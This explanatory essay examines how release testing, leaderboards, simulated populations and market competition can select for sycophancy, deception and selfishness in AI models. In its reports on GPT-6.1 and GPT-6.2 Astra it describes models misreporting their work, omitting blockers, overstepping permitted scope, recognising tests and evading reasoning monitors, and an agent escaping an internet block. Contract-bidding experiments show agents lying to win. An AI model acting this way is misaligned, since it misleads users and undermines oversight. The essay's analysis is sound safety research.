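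This account conflicts with OpenAI's on whether anyone identified the sycophancy before the launch. If testers did identify it, the company overruled a working review, and an extra test would have helped only if a bad result could block the launch. If they didn't, OpenAI lacked a way to measure it. A former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing takes the second view in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, arguing that the company hadn't run the right tests. OpenAI's promised reforms cover both possibilities. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

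### What training did and what the A/B test did

OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These changes included a new training reward from thumbs ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that any of them may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company does not report rates of sycophancy with and without each change, so the share due to the thumbs reward is unknown.

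The A/B test influenced only which of two finished models people used. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model flattered in 10 per cent of answers and the new one in 20 per cent. Training produced the whole ten-point difference. The release decision then determined whether users got a model five points above the pair's average or five points below it. OpenAI could not have chosen a more flattering model if training had not produced one, but it might well have kept the old model if the A/B test had not favoured the new one.

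Because OpenAI had already trained the model on similar feedback, the A/B test was a poor safeguard, and a win could be evidence of a problem. Suppose one update in five is noticeably more flattering than the current model, and these updates win 70 per cent of A/B tests while other updates win 50 per cent. An update that wins has a 26 per cent chance of being one of the more flattering ones, up from 20 per cent before the test. The testers' unease was useful because it was based on a different kind of observation.

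OpenAI also selects among the adjustments that make up an update, since staff test many minor ones separately before combining them. These tests can miss small side effects. If five adjustments each raised the rate of flattery by 2 percentage points, each would look harmless on a 200-prompt test, where chance alone produces differences of that size. Together they would raise it by 10 points if their effects summed, and by more if they reinforced one another. This is a reason to measure flattery again in the combined model, even when every adjustment has passed.

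### Experiments on users' preference for flattery

An A/B test selects for flattery only if flattering models score better with users. HH's results suggest that they do, but HH presumably differed from the other versions in several ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

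In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the person in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the person's conduct or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that either endorsed what they had done or didn't.

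Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to their source. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. In the live conversations, people who had talked with the sycophantic model considered themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Some described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, although it had only repeated their own view.

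The preference is clear but moderate. In the live experiment, intention to return was 0.61 points higher in the sycophantic group on a seven-point scale. The margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the answers were normally distributed, a random participant from the sycophantic group would have reported a stronger intention to return than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time. An A/B test with thousands of users could easily detect this effect, but many users would still prefer the franker model.

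These results suggest that flattery and user approval are probably positively correlated, at least when people ask about personal conflicts. They are weaker evidence of how large the correlation would be in a real release decision. The two models differed much more than most rival candidates would, because one endorsed the user and the other disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, but when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval, so a candidate that merely withheld judgment might lose few users. Participants also only said that they intended to return, which may not predict whether they would. If the reports are right, HH is better evidence on that point, because its users did return more often.

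In the live experiment, the sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 such models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The experiment therefore resembles an A/B test in which a developer compares its current model with a franker replacement, and the replacement loses. User tests could preserve sycophancy that training had already produced, even if developers never chose a model more sycophantic than the current one.

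### Retention and the one-bit estimate

One AI researcher has argued that A/B testing favours any behaviour that keeps users, including flattery, because software companies usually monitor whether users stay. A model could end every answer by suggesting another question, hide its ignorance so that the user doesn't try a rival, encourage emotional attachment, or recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free. Developers needn't intend any of this. They propose updates for many reasons, keep the ones that don't lose users, and build the next update on the result. If the updates were random, this process would be a simple form of evolution.

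The argument depends on what companies measure and how their candidates differ. OpenAI confirms that it looks at patterns of use, and The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the company wanted to raise ChatGPT's daily active users by five per cent before the end of the year. But a model can also keep users by answering correctly. If most updates differ in competence and hardly at all in manner, a retention test will mostly select for competence. The researcher replies that competence is hard to improve, while pleasing habits are easy to add. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which updates developers propose, and outsiders can't check it.

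The researcher thinks A/B testing probably hasn't played a major role in shaping models' behaviour so far, because a test that approves or rejects an update supplies a single bit of information, much less than training does.

For any one update, the estimate is about right or, if anything, too high. The test provides a full bit only if approval and rejection are equally likely. If nine in ten updates pass, it provides 0.47 bits on average.

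Small amounts of selection can accumulate, however. Suppose each proposed update changes the rate of flattery by a random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point and an average of zero, and that this change has a correlation of 0.3 with the change in retention. If the developer keeps only the updates that improve retention, the expected gain in flattery is

0.3 × 1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.12 points per proposed update,

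where 0.40 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. The researcher counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025. At that pace, a year brings 60 proposals and 7.2 points of extra flattery. The outcome would vary a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so in roughly one year out of eleven flattery would fall. If nine updates in ten pass, the expected increase over the year is only 3.2 points.

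Testing many versions at once speeds up the drift. Choosing the best of 32 versions provides five bits and, under the same assumptions, adds 0.6 points of flattery, about as much as five approve-or-reject tests in a row. The one-bit estimate is therefore a reasonable measure of each decision, but the total depends on how many decisions a company makes and whether anything corrects the drift between decisions. A sycophancy test before each release would correct it, as would a new base model if its developers didn't reuse the habits of the old one. Many product updates change only the software around the model, so 60 is a high figure for most companies.

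### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena lets a developer test many variants on people before release. Visitors choose between pairs of anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies had been testing models there under false names. The site didn't require them to publish every result.

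Meta had the most, with 27 private variants on the main site in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. Google had ten private variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

Singh and colleagues didn't have the private variants' final scores, so they couldn't establish how Meta chose among them. Instead they showed what a developer could gain by choosing the top scorer. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

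The result for the identical copies is due to chance alone. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if the margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals. Among 27 equally good candidates, the best score lies about two standard errors above the average, so a developer could gain about 22 points by luck. The larger models' 38-point gap is more likely to be real, but the evidence is borderline because the gap is only about 2.2 times its standard error. If the gap is real, the better version would win about 55 per cent of votes against the other.

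*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the gain from testing more variants, but it gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and was dissatisfied with how often its models appeared there. The Arena's operators replied that any company was free to submit more models. That answers the complaint about fairness better than the statistical one, since a score that is the highest of 27 because of luck is too high regardless of who was allowed to enter.

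Choosing among model variants can change a moral trait only if the variants really differ in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters tend to prefer validating answers, particularly in reply to false claims about moral and interpersonal matters. How much flattery a developer would add by choosing the top-scoring variant depends heavily on how much the variants differ in flattery.

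Suppose that 27 variants differ only in how often they flatter, and that voters choose the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers flatters. A variant that flatters in an extra 2 per cent of its comparisons will win an extra 0.2 per cent of them, which raises its score by about 1.4 points. If the standard deviation of the flattery rate among the variants is 2 percentage points, this effect is small compared with the 11 points of noise in the score. The correlation between flattery and score will be about 0.13, and choosing the top variant will raise the flattery rate by only half a percentage point. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the correlation rises to about 0.53 and the choice raises the flattery rate by about 11 percentage points.

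Selecting on votes therefore has little influence when the candidates are near-copies and a large influence when a developer deliberately tries out different personalities. Nobody outside Meta knows which was true of its 27 variants. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidates with different strengths, and that a clear lead on such a ranking can settle the choice.

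Private testing also gives developers training data. When Cohere's team went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of Arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A company that tests 27 variants and trains its next model on the resulting data is both selecting among models and modifying them, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings.

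The Arena's rankings are also unstable because each model's score depends on which others it is compared with. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Errors from such changes make the rankings a less precise basis for choosing models, so choosing by rank would shift flattery less, if the two are correlated.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three. The expected best score is 0.85 standard deviations above the average for three equal candidates and about 2 for 27 candidates, so the cap would cut the selection for whatever voters like by more than half. Publishing the losing variants' scores would help measure that selection, but calculating its effect on flattery would also require access to the variants.

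### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI released a model with a moral fault because users liked it, but in September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of moral faults. OpenAI had designed Astra to carry out long tasks with little supervision and planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding assistant. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work it had permission to do, without checking with the user.

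According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task was hard. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. If candidates that persist also tend to overstep, a developer who selects for finished tasks will select for overstepping too. A user test based on finished work might well have favoured GPT-6.1, but OpenAI based its decision on the traits themselves.

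This was a change from 2025, when the company's deception tests served mainly to track progress and didn't directly block a launch. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update to let such tests block a release, and the decision is consistent with that promise. It also came at a time of unusual pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general and a Senate hearing on rogue AI due later the same week. One decision can't show whether OpenAI would have withheld the model in a quieter month. (Training of the company's most capable models was on hold at the time because an agent had evaded a block on internet access, but that agent was a different model.)

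The two cases also don't show how often release decisions favour good or bad conduct. Reporters looked into HH because the update had caused an outcry, and they heard about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI had planned a prominent launch. An update that made ChatGPT slightly more flattering and passed its A/B test without complaint would leave no public record, and neither would a flattering candidate that the testers quietly rejected. OpenAI could use its own files to estimate the correlation between flattery and the user figures across every update it has tested. If the true correlation were 0.3, OpenAI would need about 85 updates for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, or 17 months of records at five updates a month.

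Developers can still build later models from one they withhold. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 and train it further with reinforcement learning for later models. Those models could inherit any deceptive tendency already present in the base, but one that came from the last stage of training would disappear with the rejected version.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, a delay of at most about seven weeks from the planned date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their access to the internet.

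The alignment results for the new model are mixed. Blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already in service, on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section headed "Blocker Deception". Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1, but the comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse than the rejected one. The new model may overstep less. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI's guide also tells developers how to write instructions that keep it working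 rather than pausing, so some users will see less of this caution than others.

Going by these results, rejecting GPT-6.1 kept a more deceptive model from reaching users, but it didn't make the deployed models more honest than before. Any improvement in GPT-6.2 over GPT-6.1 had to come from further training.

Comparing each model with its predecessor can let misconduct build up over successive releases. If a developer accepts any model that is no more than 2 percentage points worse than the last, ten releases could add 20 points of misconduct without any of them failing the test. A fixed limit on misconduct would prevent this. The comparison may also be less reliable than it seems. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised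 attacks in simulations.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that scores on alignment evaluations become more misleading as this ability grows, so a steady score may hide a decline. OpenAI could check for this by comparing the model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, where it would have less reason to suspect a test.

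## Simulated populations of models under selection

Nobody can rerun OpenAI's April 2025 update with the release decided at random, so nobody can compare what happened with what would have happened without selection. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation. They build in variation, inheritance and differential survival, run a population for many generations, and then run it again with the survivors chosen at random.

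### Twenty agents in an arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. All run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. Each round, every agent gets the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earns 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. Agents start with 1,000 units, and one whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. To replace it, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for the new agent. A run lasts 25 rounds.

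The researchers set up two markets. In the accuracy market, agents pay 500 units for a wrong answer and nothing for tokens. In the token market, they pay one unit for every token they write and nothing for mistakes. The first agents were right 37 per cent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per problem. On average, they lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 210 in the token market, and could expect to last about five rounds in either.

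In a third, neutral condition, agents had no money to lose. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents drawn at random from the whole population. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round → last | Tokens per problem, first round → last | Founding agents with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
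| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Selection in the token market lowered accuracy without rewarding wrong answers. Claude is bad at multiplying five-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and writing them out uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection didn't create it. In Frank's notation, α(accuracy) was zero in the token market, so the fall in accuracy was a correlated shift, produced entirely by the other term, Cov(accuracy, tokens) × α(tokens).

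The agents could not have planned this, because the researchers never told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. They didn't give the rules to the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts either. Instead, bankruptcy removed the prompts that made the model write at length. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check the work.

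Pilgrim and colleagues chose these two traits because earlier research had linked them, so the experiment shows that a correlated shift can happen quickly, but not how common such shifts are. They compare the token market's final agents, which are paid for useless answers, to the selfish AIs in Hendrycks's argument, but accuracy at arithmetic isn't a moral disposition. A closer test would measure something like admissions of uncertainty, which also use tokens and might disappear in the same way.

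The collapse also depended on mistakes carrying no fine. If a market charged for tokens and also fined mistakes at 500, agents like the accuracy market's final ones would lose about 373 units a round and agents like the token market's final ones about 510, so the careful agents would last longer. The two types would lose the same amount at a fine of about 340. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a mixed market of this kind as a follow-up.

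### Separating selection from biased rewriting

The neutral condition matters because Claude's rewrites aren't random. Claude tends to elaborate when asked to vary a prompt, and the more detailed prompts apparently made the agents work more carefully. Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise isn't statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but it is too large to ignore.

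In the control, the program removes agents at random, so fitness has no systematic relation to any trait and the covariance term of the Price equation averages zero. Any consistent trend must come from the equation's other term, which measures the changes that happen during copying.

Both effects change in size when measured against the neutral runs instead of the starting level. The token market cut accuracy by 27 points from the start, but left it 57 points below the neutral runs. The accuracy market raised accuracy by 57 points from the start, but only 27 points above the neutral runs. The 27-point gain over the neutral runs is probably too low an estimate of selection's effect, because only 0.74 agents a round went bankrupt in the accuracy market, so Claude did less rewriting there. If Claude's bias adds up in proportion to the number of rewrites, it contributed about 11 of the 57 points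 and selection about 46. The token market replaced 1.99 agents a round, almost exactly as many as the neutral runs. Selection may have played no part in lengthening the accuracy market's answers, since their final length wasn't significantly different from that in the neutral runs.

Biased rewriting also occurs outside this experiment. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models repeatedly rewrote computer programs without selection, using 50 versions of the instructions and 30 repetitions. The chains of rewrites kept converging on a restricted range of program structures. A trend in a population of model-written variants is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of selection.

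A/B tests raise the same problem. If ChatGPT became more flattering over a year of updates, that might be because staff proposed flattering updates, not because the tests favored them. The neutral baseline is therefore the average of all proposed updates, including the rejected ones.

### Beliefs with a score and a value

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each model as a collection of "beliefs" and uses no language models. Each belief has two numbers, v for its true value to the world and a for how good it looks on an alignment test. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but does harm (a > 0 and v < 0).

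In the simplest version, both numbers follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The formula follows from geometry. Let v = Z₁ and a = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The conditions v < 0 and a > 0 each hold on half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge with angle arccos(ρ). The deceptive share is therefore arccos(ρ)/(2π), which equals the expression above. It is 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 17 per cent when ρ = 0.5, about 10 per cent when ρ = 0.8, and zero when ρ = 1.

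A model's fitness F is its average test signal over the beliefs that the test questions bring out. The program fills the next generation by copying models with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. At first the copies are exact.

The correlation ρ largely determined how the simulation ended. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the average true value of the final beliefs rose from about zero to 0.40, and the deceptive share fell from 35 per cent to zero. The final test score stayed around 0.4, so an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't have told a harmless population from one in which a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

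Most of this follows from the assumptions. With ρ = 0, the test discards beliefs that look bad, whatever their true value. Half of those that remain are harmful, so the deceptive share must rise above its initial 25 per cent as good-looking beliefs become more common. The average true value doesn't change, so the rise in "deception" brings no extra harm.

Selection strength made little difference to the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19 and 21 per cent over the whole range of β that Eicher tried. This too follows from the design. When copies are exact, the population ends up descended from a few original models, and stronger selection speeds this up but can't produce a model better than the best original. In a later version, Eicher let beliefs mutate. Strong selection then had new variants to choose from, and it raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96.

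The later versions draw beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 on both value and signal. Deceptive beliefs have the same average signal but an average value of −0.7, and neutral beliefs are close to zero on both. When 10 per cent of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive, a result Eicher calls troubling.

The two percentages measure different things, however. The 10 per cent is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32 per cent includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, many of them from the neutral cluster. If the other two clusters supply 45 per cent each, and signal and value vary independently within a cluster, about 23 per cent of beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection at a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 24 per cent at 0.5. On those assumptions,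 the comparable rise is from about 23 or 24 per cent to 32 per cent. For a deceptive cluster of 50 per cent, the same calculation gives an initial share of 51 to 56 per cent, and the final share in the simulation was 55 per cent.

Some increase in the deceptive cluster's share is built into the setup, because benign and deceptive beliefs look equally good on the test. Selection on the test cannot separate them, and both displace the neutral ones. If the neutral cluster disappeared, the deceptive cluster's share would grow from 10 to 18 per cent. With mutation, strong selection in this version raised the test score but not true value, which stayed slightly below zero.

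Eicher also tried some remedies. On its own, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Raising ρ as the simulation went on reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also reduced test scores. The best results came from combining both remedies with mutation, which cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value. The conclusion also reports a significant gain in test scores from the combination, but the results show no detectable change. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so we can't tell which of them were necessary for the improvement. Raising ρ also assumes the hard part of the problem, that evaluators get better at recognising good values.

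### Cooperation across generations

The best-known experiment of this kind is older and concerns cooperation, a more obviously moral trait. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents are paired, and one of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. A group prospers if everyone gives generously, but each agent does better by keeping its own units. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so they can benefit from giving only through their reputation. Donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

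In Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, the richer half of the group survives after twelve rounds. Six new agents then join, read the survivors' strategies and scores, and write modified strategies of their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the simulation five times for each of three models current in 2024, with ten generations per run.

Cooperation grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. However, cooperation never developed in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their units in the first generation, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to develop. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the two that failed would also be the two least generous at the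 start one time in ten by chance.

The models also reacted differently to a new rule that let donors pay to destroy part of a recipient's wealth. Claude groups grew richer on average, although their agents almost never used this option. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters, which made their groups poorer.

It isn't clear how much of this was selection. In the most successful Claude run, survival favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Six out of about ten is close to what chance would give. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A bias in how new agents rewrite that advice could therefore account for much of the difference between the models, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. A version of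 the experiment without selection would choose survivors at random but still tell new agents that the advice came from the best performers.

Keeping that wording would matter because the agents in the donor game know from their instructions that the best-performing half will survive. An agent can therefore adopt a strategy because it expects the strategy to succeed. Pilgrim and colleagues kept their agents ignorant of the selection rule to exclude this possibility.

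Later tests suggest that a developer's models can become far more or far less cooperative within a few generations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while Google's models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes present their simulated generations as an idealised picture of successive releases by AI companies. OpenAI's and Google's actual releases moved in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with a single strong pressure for or against cooperation.

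Results also depend on the game. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models nearly always defect in social dilemmas that have no mechanism, such as reputation, to sustain cooperation. The exception was GPT-4o, which had cooperated least in the donor game.

### Competition without a population

Two other experiments often appear in discussions of selection, although neither has a population of agents in which some survive and others don't.

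In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract, such as building an online shop in 14 days for at most $5,000. Each agent has a private profile of its real abilities and costs. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders claim, and a second copy of GPT-4o checks the claims against the profiles. After a session, the bidder reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers tested six models in 50 scenarios and allowed one rewrite.

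The table averages the results for the six models when their instructions didn't mention deception.

| Measure | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with at least one false claim | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues describe deception here as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population uses it. A single agent that edits its instructions once can't show this. Losing bidders aren't discarded and no other agent inherits from the winners, so the change isn't selection but an agent revising its own instructions to try to win after a loss. Selection would also have had little variation to act on, because the models lied in nearly nine out of ten sessions before they rewrote anything.

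The starting win rates are also odd. The client's instructions require it to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100 per cent, but the reported rates in these single-turn contests never add up to more than 16 per cent. The rise from 6 to 37 per cent may therefore be partly an artefact.

Lying was bound to help in this arena. In the example the paper prints in full, one bidder is too slow and the other too expensive, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client is told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but can't check whether those promises are true. Lying also doesn't hurt a bidder's reputation, because nobody finds out.

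In a smaller experiment, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after the researchers told agents to improve without lying. In ten scenarios, these agents still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns, and some made more false claims per session than agents without such guidance. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of advice given to dishonest bidders, so it provides little evidence of how an honest bidder would fare.

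El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, the experiment with simulated shoppers, voters and readers, comes closer to selection because the audience chooses between messages. But the audience chooses for only one round, before the fine-tuning, and no model competes for survival.

The link between approval and misconduct looks less regular in a second version of the experiment, in which El and Zou defined the audience members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. Training also increased the models' appeal to this audience, and the average gains in sales and elections were larger than in the main version. Yet only five of the ten rates of misconduct rose, compared with nine in the main version. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose for both models, whereas disinformation and harmful encouragement on social media fell for both. The kinds of misconduct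 that competition encourages may therefore depend on the audience.

The researchers also tested one retrained Llama model, which had also learned to predict the shoppers' comments, on people. They preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Misrepresentation can't explain much of that advantage. GPT-4o flagged it in only 2.6 per cent of the model's pitches, and if all of those had won instead of half, the overall rate would have risen by 1.3 points. People seem to have liked something else about the pitches, and misrepresentation rose slightly alongside it.

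Both experiments show that a system that adapts to approval can become less truthful when that approval depends on claims the judge can't check, whether the system adapts by selection, by gradient updates or by rewriting its own instructions. El and Zou point out that real customers, unlike the simulated shoppers, can look things up and may punish invented details.

### How far the simulations are from real development

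In the experiments of Pilgrim and colleagues and of Vallinder and Hughes, agents inherit text in the form of a prompt or strategy. This text can change an agent's behaviour a great deal in one step, and anyone can read it. The weights stay the same, so deleting the text restores the original model. A disposition trained into the weights is harder to find and remove. These experiments are therefore a closer match for the part of development in which companies try different system prompts.

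The populations are small, so traits also spread by chance. In the neutral runs of the arithmetic market, an average of 32 per cent of the final agents descended from the most successful of the twenty founders, although it had no advantage over the others. A developer choosing among four training runs has an even smaller population and goes through far fewer generations than a simulation that makes 50 replacements in 25 rounds.

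The largest difference is that the researchers decide what counts as success. Pilgrim and colleagues set the fine for a wrong answer, and their results imply that changing it by a few hundred units could decide whether careful agents survive. Eicher sets the correlation between test scores and true value, the most important factor in his model. Real developers don't know that correlation for their own tests. To estimate it, they would have to compare many models' test scores with their behavior after release, and they have no record of how the rejected models would have behaved.

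## Competition among models in use

Researchers decided what counted as success in the simulations, but for deployed models millions of users and firms decide it, each for their own reasons, and their money helps pay for later models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this competition will favour selfish and deceptive AIs. Others reply that people control which AIs get built, as breeders control which dogs have puppies.

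### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even if he feels no malice, because the mother is ready to mate again sooner and he leaves more cubs of his own.

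In Hendrycks's central example for AIs, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has all the options the first has, plus some others. Hendrycks expects it to do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices, and he expects other companies to copy whatever does better.

Extra options help only an agent that judges the risks well. Suppose a fraud would earn a company $10,000 but has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost the company $300,000 in fines and lost customers. The expected cost is $15,000, so even an unscrupulous AI should decline. An AI that wrongly estimated the chance of discovery at 2 per cent would go ahead and lose $5,000 on average. The argument therefore depends on how often misconduct goes undetected.

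Hendrycks also lists traits that could help an AI spread, such as being useful or merely seeming useful. When an AI knows more than the people who judge it, they may reward it for repeating their mistakes, which encourages sycophancy. An AI that is hard to switch off will tend to stay in use. A charming one will too, because people who have grown attached to it will be outraged at any suggestion of destroying it.

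His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up control for performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and language models turned out to have abilities nobody had planned. This shows that competition can favour opaque systems, but opaque systems aren't necessarily dishonest.

Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness also weakens his conclusion. He counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it has no idea what a human is. By that standard, an honest AI accountant that replaced ten people would be selfish. We could therefore learn that selfish AIs, in this sense, are spreading and still know little about whether they lie.

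Hendrycks argues that nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection, even though developers choose AIs deliberately, which might seem to make it artificial selection. He says developers have less freedom than they seem to. They choose what keeps them competitive, so their choices follow market demand, and a company that selected against selfish traits might lose to one that didn't. He adds that anyone who considers the pressure negligible has to argue either that natural selection won't occur, or that AIs will adapt slowly, come in few kinds and face mild competition.

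### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that this is enough to predict which traits will spread. Dogs have varied, inherited their traits and reproduced at different rates for thousands of years, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. *Blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses the survivors, usually produces selfishness.

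Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith's view that the difference between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they argue that it matters a great deal for predicting character. They accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of natural selection to establish that AIs undergo it, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

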